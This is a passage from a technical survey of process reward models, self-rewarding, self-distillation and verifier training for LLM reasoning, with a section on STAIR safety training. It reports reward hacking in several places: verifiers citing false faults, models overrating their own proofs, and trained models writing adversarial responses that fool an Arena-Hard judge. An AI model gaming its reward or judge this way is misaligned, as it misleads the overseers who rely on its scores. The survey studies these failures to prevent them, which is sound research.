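The 72B model's apparent decline under ordinary self-rewarding is due to three competition problems. On the four larger benchmarks, the process-based method still produced larger gains than ordinary self-rewarding, by 1.7 points at 7B and 1.1 at 72B. The best evidence is the 7B model's gain on MATH, which was 3.8 points with the process-based method and 1.2 with ordinary self-rewarding.

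Even this lead can't be attributed to step size, because the judging format also changed, from scores to pairwise comparisons. Comparing whole solutions in pairs and scoring single steps would separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues report neither run. Their method also builds each training solution from the best step at every point, so later pairs start from better partial solutions than the ordinary method provides.

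The 72B model also came to use fewer, longer steps during training. On MATH, its average solution went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while its average step grew from 61 to 97 units of text. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 510 units per solution before training and 530 after, so total length hardly changed. The 7B model's average fell from 9.4 steps to 5.2.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the longer steps as a sign of higher quality, but they also connect them with the model's preferences as a judge. A candidate that does two steps' worth of work gets closer to the answer, so the judge may prefer it to one that does a single step correctly. Whatever the cause, the feedback becomes less detailed as steps get longer. If the trend continued, a step would eventually cover most of the solution, and step-level training would become whole-response training.

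### Who taught the judge?

Before fine-tuning, the 7B model picked the better of two steps only 57.2% of the time when given three examples in its prompt, and the 72B model did so 73.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy to 92.8% and 95.6% before self-rewarding started. Accuracy didn't measurably improve in later rounds, where the largest change from M1 was 1.2 points, or six of the 500 test items.

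To make the judging examples, Zhang and colleagues first trained a 72-billion-parameter process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels. They used a tree search to generate alternative steps and had the reward model pick the best and worst. Then o1 compared the two steps in each pair, once in each order, and explained its choice. The researchers kept a pair only if o1 chose the same step both times and agreed with the reward model. The judge's training therefore depended on outside information, from PRM800K's human labellers and from o1, which is considerably stronger than the 7B model the judge was helping to train.

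The 92.8% is hard to interpret because the 500 test items come from the same pool. It measures agreement with the reward model and o1 only on pairs where those two agreed, a selection that removed many pairs of similar quality. During self-rewarding, the model must compare all six candidates, including ones of similar quality, and it is probably less accurate on those.

"Self-rewarding" is still a fair name for the later rounds, which use no new labels. But it is unclear whether the model improves more by judging itself than it would with a separate judge. An experimenter could test this by having the original process reward model choose the pairs and keeping everything else the same. If the results matched, self-judging would save the memory needed for a second model during training, but the improvement would come from the supervision used to build the judge.

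### Rewards from the model's own probabilities

A model can also score its steps without writing any judgements. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPRO, a method that uses probabilities training computes anyway. SPRO uses the same implicit reward as PRIME, the log-ratio of a token's probabilities under a trained model and a reference model, but computes it from the model that is learning to solve the problems instead of a separate model.

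For response $i$, SPRO adds up the log-ratios as far as token $t$:

$$R_{i,t} = \beta \sum_{j \le t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,j} \mid x, y_{i,<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,j} \mid x, y_{i,<j})}$$

It then compares this running total with those of the other responses in the group, and adds the difference to the response's usual GRPO advantage, $A_i$:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \big(R_{i,t} - \operatorname{mean}_k R_{k,t}\big)$$

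The mean in the second part covers only responses that are at least $t$ tokens long. Suppose three of four responses reach the hundredth token, with running totals of 0.06, 0.02 and −0.02. Their mean is 0.02, so the three responses get +0.04, 0 and −0.04 at that point. If only one response is that long, it gets 0, so a response gains nothing just by continuing after the others have stopped. Wu and colleagues call each token position a step, but the hundredth token may belong to Step 2 of one solution and Step 4 of another.

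The outcome reward behind $A_i$ still comes from a program that checks answers or runs tests on code. This matters because the trained model starts as a copy of the reference, so every log-ratio is initially zero and the token rewards can reflect only what training has already changed. Wu and colleagues justify the token rewards with a result that every language model is optimal for some reward function. But the result also applies to a model that keeps making mistakes, and that model's reward function may reward those mistakes.

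The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model for 432 updates with each method. The average below covers five mathematics and two coding benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy | MATH (500 problems) | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 64.0% | – |
| GRPO | 32.3% | 66.4% | 272 |
| PRIME | 33.4% | 72.2% | 1,068 |
| SPRO | 36.6% | 74.2% | 228 |

SPRO beat GRPO by 4.3 points. Most of the gain was in mathematics, with only about one point on the coding tests. The 12.9% improvement in the paper's abstract is a relative gain, from 34.2% to 38.6% on a different set of tests. Both methods used the same answer checker, and SPRO's extra term adds no outside information, so this comparison isolates the effect of self-derived credit fairly well. SPRO was also slightly faster per update because its responses were shorter. Its lead in average score was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B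 (22.4% versus 21.0% for GRPO).

The ablation shows that SPRO's way of using the log-ratios is essential. Using each token's log-ratio directly as a reward and normalising all the rewards together, as PRIME does, caused accuracy to fall from 35.6% at update 120 to 11.4% at update 160. Replacing single log-ratios with running totals delayed the collapse until update 412. Comparing the totals at matching positions prevented it, and accuracy reached 39.9% by update 596.

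A likely cause of the collapse is a feedback loop. When training makes a token more probable, its log-ratio rises, which increases its reward and makes it more probable again. Subtracting the average at each position removes the part of this increase that all the responses share. The ablation shows how to keep token rewards stable, but it doesn't include a run without them, so the evidence that they help comes from the comparison with GRPO.

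### A verifier that learns from its corrections

In *SAPO*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) keep a separate verifier, but in each round they start it as a copy of the problem-solving model and train it to predict whether each step is correct. They designed the method for models with up to about 2 billion parameters, which are usually too weak to judge text when prompted.

The labels come from a version of the rollout method that needs less compute. The previous round's verifier scores every step, and the largest drop between neighbouring steps marks the suspected first mistake. If it scores the five bakery steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the largest drop is at Step 4. The problem-solving model then completes the solution several times each from the end of Step 3 and the end of Step 4. If some completions from Step 3 reach the known answer and none from Step 4 do, Step 4 stays labelled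 as the first mistake. If completions from Step 4 also succeed, the method relabels Step 4 as correct, and if those from Step 3 all fail, it relabels Step 3 as wrong.

SAPO runs rollouts from only two points in each solution, which Chen and colleagues found took a third to a half of the computation needed to label every step. The updated verifier then scores each solution by averaging its step scores, and the problem-solving model trains on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring solutions. SAPO therefore uses step scores to choose its training data, but doesn't give individual steps separate credit when it trains the model.

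After three rounds, SAPO beat GRPO on grade-school mathematics for two of the three models tested. Llama-3.2-1B scored 34.2% with SAPO and 26.5% with GRPO, and Gemma-2-2B scored 49.7% and 44.7%. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GRPO was better, at 46.2% compared with 41.6%. These comparisons also change the training algorithm, so the ablations are more informative about the step labels:

| Version of SAPO | Qwen, 0.5B | Llama, 1B |
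|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.6% | 34.2% |
| Step labels based only on the final answer | 39.7% | 32.4% |
| Corrections at random steps | 40.9% | 31.7% |
| No verifier, only answer checks | 40.7% | 32.8% |
| No extra verifier training on the rollouts | 40.3% | 33.7% |

Every removal lowered accuracy, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 1.9 points, so no single row is convincing. The consistent direction is mildly encouraging, but each column compares all its rows with the same full run, so the same pattern would appear if that run was lucky.

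The verifier was not very reliable on its own. On a separate set of solutions to grade-school problems, the rollout check rejected the verifier's labels for 51% to 55% of solutions, even after the third round. Much of the useful information must therefore have come from the rollouts, which depend on known answers. SAPO doesn't need people or a stronger model to label steps, but the model still needs an answer key to correct itself.

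### Learning from feedback on an earlier attempt

In on-policy self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher. As the student, it answers a question normally. As the teacher, it has extra information in its prompt and rates the student's answer one token at a time. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) gives correct answers, test cases and compiler errors as examples of the extra information, which still comes from outside the model.

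Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. If $f$ is the feedback and $v$ is any token that could come next, the advantage of $v$ at position $t$ is

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

After writing "22 ×" in Step 4 of the bakery problem, the model might give "2" a probability of 80% and "1" a probability of 10% without feedback. With a correct solution in the prompt, it might give them 20% and 70%. The advantage is then log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39 for "2" and log(0.7/0.1) ≈ +1.95 for "1". Training therefore makes the incorrect "2" less likely and the correct "1" more likely, even though the student never wrote "1". In Steps 1 to 3, the two sets of predictions would mostly agree, so the advantages would be close to zero.

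The teacher doesn't write anything. It only recalculates probabilities for the existing answer, which is much faster than generating a new one.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, but SDPO had error messages and test results to learn from, while GRPO had only a score. This is one of the few experiments that can separate the effect of extra information from that of finer credit. The researchers also tested a version of SDPO that averaged the token advantages into one number per response. It had the same feedback but gave every token equal credit, as GRPO does, and it still beat GRPO. Giving tokens individual credit improved the result further, and the best version compared the 100 most likely tokens at each position.

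The method also worked when the only outside information was whether an attempt was right or wrong. In these tests on science questions and tool use, the teacher used a successful attempt from the same group when rating a failed one. SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

Another ablation varied what the teacher could read on the programming problems:

| Information given to the teacher | Student accuracy after training |
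|---|---|
| Errors and test results | 39.9% |
| A correct solution by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the student's original attempt | 44.5% |

Adding the original attempt made results worse because the teacher's output tended to stay close to it. A teacher fixed as the starting model gave 48.8% accuracy, and two kinds of slowly changing teacher gave 49.3% and 50.6%. When the teacher changed as fast as the student, training became unstable and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the starting model's ability to use feedback, which smaller models often lack. SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models and worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

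Detailed feedback is especially useful when every attempt fails, because GRPO then gives the model nothing to learn from. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model separately on each of nine very hard programming questions. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training.

### When the teacher has seen the answer

A teacher model with the solution in its prompt doesn't need to hesitate, and a student that copies its style may lose the useful habit of hesitating. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 100 fairly hard mathematics problems. Its normal responses averaged about 13,000 tokens and 182 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With a full solution in the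 prompt, its responses averaged 1,900 tokens and nine such words.

To see whether the difference mattered, they fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses of each kind.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Correct responses written normally | 51.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Correct responses written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

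Every response in both sets had the right answer, but training on one of the sets did great damage. The model learned to write as though it already had the solution, which made it less likely to detect a mistake when it didn't have one.

SDPO caused a similar problem. When the teacher could read full solutions, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Hiding the reasoning part of the solution from the teacher reduced the loss, but accuracy still ended below its starting point. Kim and colleagues also ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty. Responses became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with SDPO. This supports their explanation, because the penalty changed how the model wrote without giving it any solutions.

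They attribute the difference from Hübotter's results to the variety of the training problems. With 128 or fewer mathematics questions, SDPO quickly learned to answer them in far fewer words. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training questions. The chemistry questions in Hübotter's experiments were of only six main types, and the programming experiment used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation, though some of the tests were held back during training. Short, confident answers work well on familiar problems, where there is less need to reconsider. The 48.8% on LiveCodeBench measures how well the model learned a particular set of problems, and may be a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

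One response is to give the student guidance it can follow. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) adjusts the teacher's targets to the student's current state and varies how strongly the student follows them. It reports consistent improvements in reasoning, including on tasks outside the training domain.

Token-by-token comparison has another limitation, which better hints wouldn't remove. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that existing methods of this kind can settle on a suboptimal strategy because they judge each token only by the disagreement at that position. Suppose a model sets out the bakery problem in a way that makes it easy to forget the half price later. The comparison penalises the wrong number in Step 4 but not the layout that led to it. The paper's algorithm, DistIL, counts later disagreements against earlier choices, so it would penalise the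 layout as well.

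## Do strong reasoning models still need a separate process reward model?

Strong reasoning models don't seem to need a separate process reward model for problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek trained its R1 model without one, and in a 2025 test two prompted reasoning models found mistakes more reliably than the best trained process reward model. But the reasoning models wrote far more text to reach each judgement. Training a model to judge still helps when the base model and the amount of text are held fixed. For proofs, which have no final answer to check, DeepSeek trained a verifier, although it scores whole proofs instead of single steps.

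### What DeepSeek tried

The best-known case against process reward models comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its first major reasoning model. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a 671-billion-parameter base model using GRPO. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format, and it did not score individual steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

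DeepSeek had also tried process reward models early in the project. The paper gives three reasons why they didn't work well:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model takes more compute and complicates the training.

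The paper concludes only that process reward models are good at reranking solutions and guiding search, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computation. It adds that its failures don't show that the approach can't work. It gives no accuracy figures for these trials and doesn't say how DeepSeek labelled the steps or which model it trained. The choice of model matters because, in the same project, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME for models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but began to work at 32 billion.

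Reward hacking is a problem for any learned reward model, and DeepSeek avoided outcome reward models as well as process reward models for reasoning problems. It therefore made this choice at least partly because it trusted a program's scores more than a learned model's, whether the model scored steps or whole responses.

DeepSeek also tried tree search. The model split its answers into marked steps, and a value model guided the search by estimating the chance of success from an unfinished solution. DeepSeek planned to improve both models by training them on the results. However, text offers vastly more possible continuations than a board game, and limiting the search left the model stuck on mediocre solutions. The step scorer failed here too, because a precise value model proved hard to train.

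*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar failure. The researchers split reasoning into steps at sentence ends, line breaks and explicit tags. They scored the steps with a model as judge, by matching intermediate values against rules, and by measures of the model's uncertainty, and they combined these scores with the outcome reward in several ways. None of these methods gave a useful training signal for any of the three model sizes on either of the two datasets. The rewards that seemed plausible for linear algebra and for logical inference were quite different, so the researchers doubted that any design would carry over to other tasks.

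Two independent failures make it less likely that DeepSeek was just unlucky. But other groups have reported gains, for example with the selected-steps rule in *ScalePRM* and with step-level rewards for FaithMed's medical agents. These results suggest that step rewards are easy to get wrong and that a developer with a reliable answer checker can do very well without them.

### Do reasoning models judge steps better?

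A separate process reward model would be redundant if learning to solve problems also taught a model to find mistakes. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by prompting reasoning models to find the first wrong step in solutions from ProcessBench. DeepSeek-R1 averaged an F1 of 83.5 and the Qwen team's QwQ-32B averaged 83.7, while the best of the trained process reward models averaged 78.3.

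The table arranges their results by number of parameters. The ordinary models and the process reward models all belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

| Parameters | Ordinary model, prompted | Reasoning model, prompted | Trained process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32.6 | 53.0 (distilled from R1) | 73.5 |
| 32 billion | 49.3 | 76.7 (distilled from R1), 83.7 (QwQ) | – |
| 72 billion | 61.2 | – | 78.3 |
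| 671 billion | – | 83.5 (DeepSeek-R1) | – |

Only the 7-billion-parameter row has both a reasoning model and a trained process reward model, and there the process reward model leads by 20 points. At larger sizes, the models being compared differ in size, training and thinking time. Size can't explain QwQ's lead, since it has less than half the parameters of the process reward model it beat. Thinking time might explain it, because QwQ writes a long chain of reasoning before giving its verdict, whereas the process reward model only outputs scores.

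Feng and colleagues attribute the judging ability to "pure" reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek-R1's training also included fine-tuning on written examples and learned reward models for general tasks. R1-Zero would have been a better test. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the distilled models and only fine-tuned them on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. Even so, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 27 points higher than the ordinary Qwen model of that size. A model can evidently acquire much of the judging ability by imitating a reasoning model.

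Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 17,000 mathematics problems with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, and tested it during training. The training used no step labels, but the model's ProcessBench score rose along with its problem-solving accuracy. On GSM8K and MATH, its judgment of steps improved sharply in the first 80 updates, while its accuracy improved more gradually.

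Feng and colleagues take this to mean that the model learns to recognise valid reasoning before it can produce it. A simpler explanation for the early jump is that a base model is bad at following instructions and soon learns to state its verdict in a usable form. Song and colleagues found such a formatting effect in their own training runs. Counting only the usable verdicts at each point would help distinguish the two explanations.

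Models also judged solutions more accurately when they could solve the problem themselves. DeepSeek-R1 correctly judged 82% of solutions to problems it solved and 69% of solutions to those it didn't. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 73% and 31%. This could be because solving and judging draw on the same skill, but it could also be because harder problems are harder to judge.

Feng and colleagues also had models judge someone else's solution with their own solution in the prompt as a reference. This raised the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model's F1 from 45.1 to 63.9. (Its score without a reference was 49.3 in the main comparison, so repeat runs or different prompts can move these numbers by several points.) The reasoning models' scores fell slightly, from 83.7 to 83.0 for QwQ-32B and from 83.5 to 81.1 for DeepSeek-R1. They probably didn't benefit because they already work through the problem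 while judging, which again suggests that part of their lead comes from thinking time.

### Choosing among a model's own solutions

Feng and colleagues also had QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 write up to 64 solutions per problem, then compared three ways of choosing an answer: majority voting, the 72-billion-parameter process reward model, and "Self-PRM", in which each model scores its own solutions. The problems came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and CNMO 2024, a Chinese competition.

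The published percentages imply 30, 30 and 18 problems, or 78 in total. The table converts them into the number of problems solved. (One score, 76.7% on the Chinese competition, doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems and counts as 14 here.)

| Model and method | 8 samples | 16 samples | 32 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, majority vote | 62 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| QwQ-32B, process reward model | 61 | 62 | 64 | 64 |
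| QwQ-32B, its own scores | 63 | 66 | 67 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1, majority vote | 61 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1, process reward model | 62 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1, its own scores | 62 | 64 | 66 | 66 |

With a single attempt, QwQ-32B solved 56 problems and DeepSeek-R1 solved 57. Every method of choosing among several answers improved on these results. The separate process reward model did no better overall than counting votes, which takes almost no extra computation. Self-scoring did slightly better than both, leading by two problems for each model at 64 samples.

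A difference of two problems could easily be noise, and the data are inconsistent in at least one place. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B's majority vote over eight samples scored 76.7%, although only 73.3% of the problems had a right answer among eight samples. That is impossible if both figures come from the same samples. The stronger result is that the process reward model never beat a majority vote by more than one problem at any sample size. There was room to do better, since QwQ-32B produced at least one right solution to 73 of the 78 problems in 64 samples.

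Self-scoring also performs poorly on hard problems, where Feng and colleagues report that its precision, the share of approved solutions that are correct, is below 10%. On one problem from the Chinese competition, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions, but only two of those were correct. DeepSeek-R1 approved 39 solutions to the same problem, of which ten were correct.

Precision has to be low when there are hardly any right solutions to find, so it helps to compare how often a model approves right and wrong ones. The paper lists 12 hard problems for QwQ-32B and 14 for DeepSeek-R1, with 64 solutions each. Adding up its counts gives:

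| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions among all samples | 18 of 768 | 107 of 896 |
| Right solutions approved | 6 of 18 (33%) | 37 of 107 (35%) |
| Wrong solutions approved | 168 of 750 (22%) | 165 of 789 (21%) |
| Precision | 3% | 18% |

DeepSeek-R1's precision is higher mainly because more of its solutions were correct. Both models approved about a third of the correct solutions and a fifth of the wrong ones, so on these problems their approval is only weak evidence that a solution is correct. A high ProcessBench score evidently doesn't mean a model can judge its own solutions to the problems it finds hardest. The ProcessBench solutions came from other, mostly weaker models, and a strong reasoner may find their mistakes easier to spot than its own.

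### What happens at equal compute?

How well a prompted model judges depends heavily on the prompt and on how much the model writes. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) also tested QwQ-32B on ProcessBench and got 74.5 from a single reading of each solution, nine points below the figure in Feng and colleagues' paper. The 72-billion-parameter process reward model scores higher than 74.5.

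The paper then tested the same models with more computation. The judge either assessed the whole solution eight times and took a majority vote, or assessed each step separately. ProcessBench solutions average about 7.6 steps, so the two methods require roughly the same amount of computation.

| Way of judging | R1-distilled, 7B | R1-distilled, 32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, once | 54.5 | 75.5 | 74.5 |
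| Whole solution, eight times | 60.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| Each step, once | 64.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| Each step, with repeated votes | 73.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 |

The two middle rows use the same model and about the same amount of computation, so comparing them isolates the effect of the unit being judged fairly well. Judging one step at a time was about one to four points better at finding mistakes. The experiment didn't test whether it would make a better training reward.

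The bottom row shows that extra computation can substitute for training. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model just matched the trained process reward model of its size, which scores 73.5. If each step received eight votes, the reasoning model had to write about 60 assessments per solution, while the process reward model needed one pass and generated no text.

In best-of-N, a developer can free up computation for better judging by sampling fewer solutions. In one paper's tests across seven mathematics, coding and science benchmarks, prompted reasoning models choosing among eight solutions beat trained reward models choosing among 64 by 4.3% to 6.6%, using similar or less total computation. The advantage was especially clear on code. The paper suggests this is partly because process reward models have often been trained only on mathematics, and partly because splitting text at line breaks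 works badly for code.

However, these solutions came from ordinary models, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest there is less to gain when a strong reasoning model writes them. The trade is also less attractive during GRPO training, because smaller groups more often give no signal.

None of this shows whether a judge that can already reason is worth training. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, tested that more directly by comparing prompted reasoning models with lightly trained versions of the same models. To make the training data, they had QwQ-32B-Preview write step-by-step checks of solutions from PRM800K, then kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. This used about 8,000 of those labels. Training the largest judge on these checks took four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

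With the same number of tokens per judgement, the trained judge beat the prompted one by 7.2% on part of ProcessBench. The 14-billion-parameter version also beat a process reward model that had the same base and was trained on all 712,000 labels but wrote no reasoning. Training a model to judge and giving it time to reason therefore seem to work well together, and the training needs far less labelling than it did in 2023.

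Some of the benefit of training comes from making the judge more dependable. Changing a few words in the instructions shifted a prompted judge's F1 by three to four points. Prompted judges also repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, gave verdicts in the wrong format, or started solving the problem instead of checking the solution. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by more than 70 F1 points after training, and much of that gain probably came from learning to give usable verdicts.

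*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It trains a judge without step labels by optimising its judgements of several solutions together, then compares it with the same base model, given the same prompt, judging each solution on its own. Training helped especially on harder problems, where the base model's separate judgements were less reliable. No 2026 study seems to have compared a trained process reward model with one of that year's strongest reasoning models at equal compute, so the current size of the advantage is unknown.

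### When there is no answer to check

A program that assigns outcome rewards by comparing final answers can't score a proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and approved other invalid proofs. When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. The judging ability that Feng and colleagues observed doesn't appear to have been enough for checking proofs.

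DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound with minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The training problems came from a pool of 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs. The verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the mathematicians' score and $s'$ is the verifier's, provided that its output followed the required format.

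Because this reward depends only on the score, a verifier can earn it by correctly giving a flawed proof 0 while citing a fault that doesn't exist. To prevent this, mathematicians also scored the verifier's written analyses, and DeepSeek used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the cited faults are real and justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with a false explanation earned little. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before.

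The next stage trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. Its reward, when the response had the right format, was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gave its own proof, and $m$ is the rating of its self-assessment. If the verifier gives a proof 0 but the model gave it a perfect score, the reward is 0. If the model also gave it 0 and described the fault accurately, the reward is 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets a reward of 1. The model therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, and a much higher one for fixing it.

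As the model's proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data. DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used further checks to confirm the faults it reported. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses gave it, or a 1 if no analysis found a real fault. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

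The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts checked the proofs. These results took a great deal of computation. The model started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

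It is less clear which parts of the method were necessary. The rise from 0.85 to 0.96 is the only ablation result with a number, and the meta-verifier that supplied the training reward also measured the improvement. The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that training and evaluating with the same family of judges is circular. The same objection applies to DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, which its own verifier marked. The expert-marked competitions avoid this problem, but they test the whole system. DeepSeek's paper reports no run without the self-assessment reward, and none with a prompted reasoning model in place of the trained verifier.

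DeepSeekMath-V2 is a good argument for training a verifier, but a weaker one for process reward models. The verifier examines the steps but gives each proof a single score, so no step gets separate credit. The verifier doesn't stay separate either. DeepSeek started the proof writer from the verifier's weights, and in the competition tests one model both wrote and checked the proofs.

### What developers use now

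Public accounts of current practice are scarce. One is *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, an October 2026 report on a model for Indian languages. Its developers use programs to grade mathematics, multiple-choice questions and required formatting, and a trained judge for tasks that a program can't grade. They trained the judge on preferences from other models and haven't yet checked it against the preferences of people who speak these languages.

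That judge has no access to the model's hidden reasoning. Similarly, DeepSeek scored only the final summary for R1's helpfulness reward, to interfere less with the reasoning. In the Indian-language model, the length of the reasoning drifted because nothing in the judge's score controlled it. Rewarding a target length shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's AIME score by more than 25 points. The developers now recommend penalizing length only when it falls outside a permitted range.

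Using a reasoning model as the judge doesn't make the reward safe to optimise. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models against judges that scored whole responses. Training against a judge that didn't reason led to severe reward hacking. Training against a reasoning judge produced models that scored well with a stronger "gold-standard" judge, but they had learned to write adversarial responses that also scored well with the language model that judges Arena-Hard.

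## What do the ablations show for safety training?

In the safety experiments below, teaching a model to reason about a request before answering helped far more than scoring single steps. *STAIR* has the cleanest comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, its step-level DPO beat whole-response DPO by about 0.03, whereas the reasoning format added about 0.25 and two further rounds of training added about 0.18. Other papers also report gains from step-level information, but their step-level versions were trained on pairs that the alternatives lacked. None of these experiments replaces a model's own scores with those of a separate process reward model while keeping everything else the same.

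A request for help with something dangerous has no final answer that a program can check. Safety training also has to avoid two opposite failures, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal). The first is more likely when the request arrives as a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of the first failure alone.

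### How STAIR scores a step

STAIR first fine-tunes the model on responses that GPT-4o wrote to nearly 20,000 prompts, about half of them harmful and half ordinary. Each response is a series of titled reasoning steps, starting with an analysis of the request, followed by a final answer that either helps or refuses. This teaches the model to reason in the same way and to mark where each step begins and ends.

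The model then generates its own training data by tree search. From an unfinished line of reasoning it samples four candidates for the next step, picks one and continues to a final answer. It rates that answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and labels it safe or unsafe. Rescaling both ratings to run from −1 to 1 gives $H$ for helpfulness and $S$ for safety, and the reward is

$$R = SH + 2S = S(H + 2)$$

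Since $H + 2$ is always between 1 and 3, the reward is positive for every safe answer and negative for every unsafe one. The table compares four possible answers to a harmful request, and includes the plain sum of the two ratings to show why the researchers needed a different formula.

| Answer to a harmful request | $H$ | $S$ | $H + S$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed help | 1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
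| Vague, useless help | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Bare refusal | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal with a safer suggestion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The sum gives detailed help the same score as a bare refusal. STAIR's reward ranks detailed help last, because helpfulness lowers the score of an unsafe answer. STAIR derives the formula from three requirements. Safe answers must always score higher than unsafe ones, helpfulness must raise the reward of safe answers and lower that of unsafe ones, and fixing one rating at a suitable constant must reduce the reward to the other rating. The formula meets the third requirement because it becomes $H + 2$ when $S = 1$, and $S$ when $H = -1$.

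A step's value is the average reward of the final answers that the search reached through it. Say one candidate step points out the real purpose of a disguised request, and four completions from it end in three bare refusals and one refusal with a safer suggestion. Its value is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.25. Another candidate accepts the request's stated purpose, and its four completions end in one bare refusal and three detailed answers, so its value is (1 − 3 − 3 − 3)/4 = −2. Because the two candidates follow the same earlier steps, they can form a training pair for step-level DPO if the better one's value and the gap between the two values are both large enough.

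This is close to Math-Shepherd's soft label, but it uses the model's own ratings instead of an answer key. Because the model never judges the step itself, a badly reasoned step that happens to lead to refusals gets a high value.

To decide where to look next, the search picks the candidate with the highest

$$v_i + 1.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_i}{n_i}}$$

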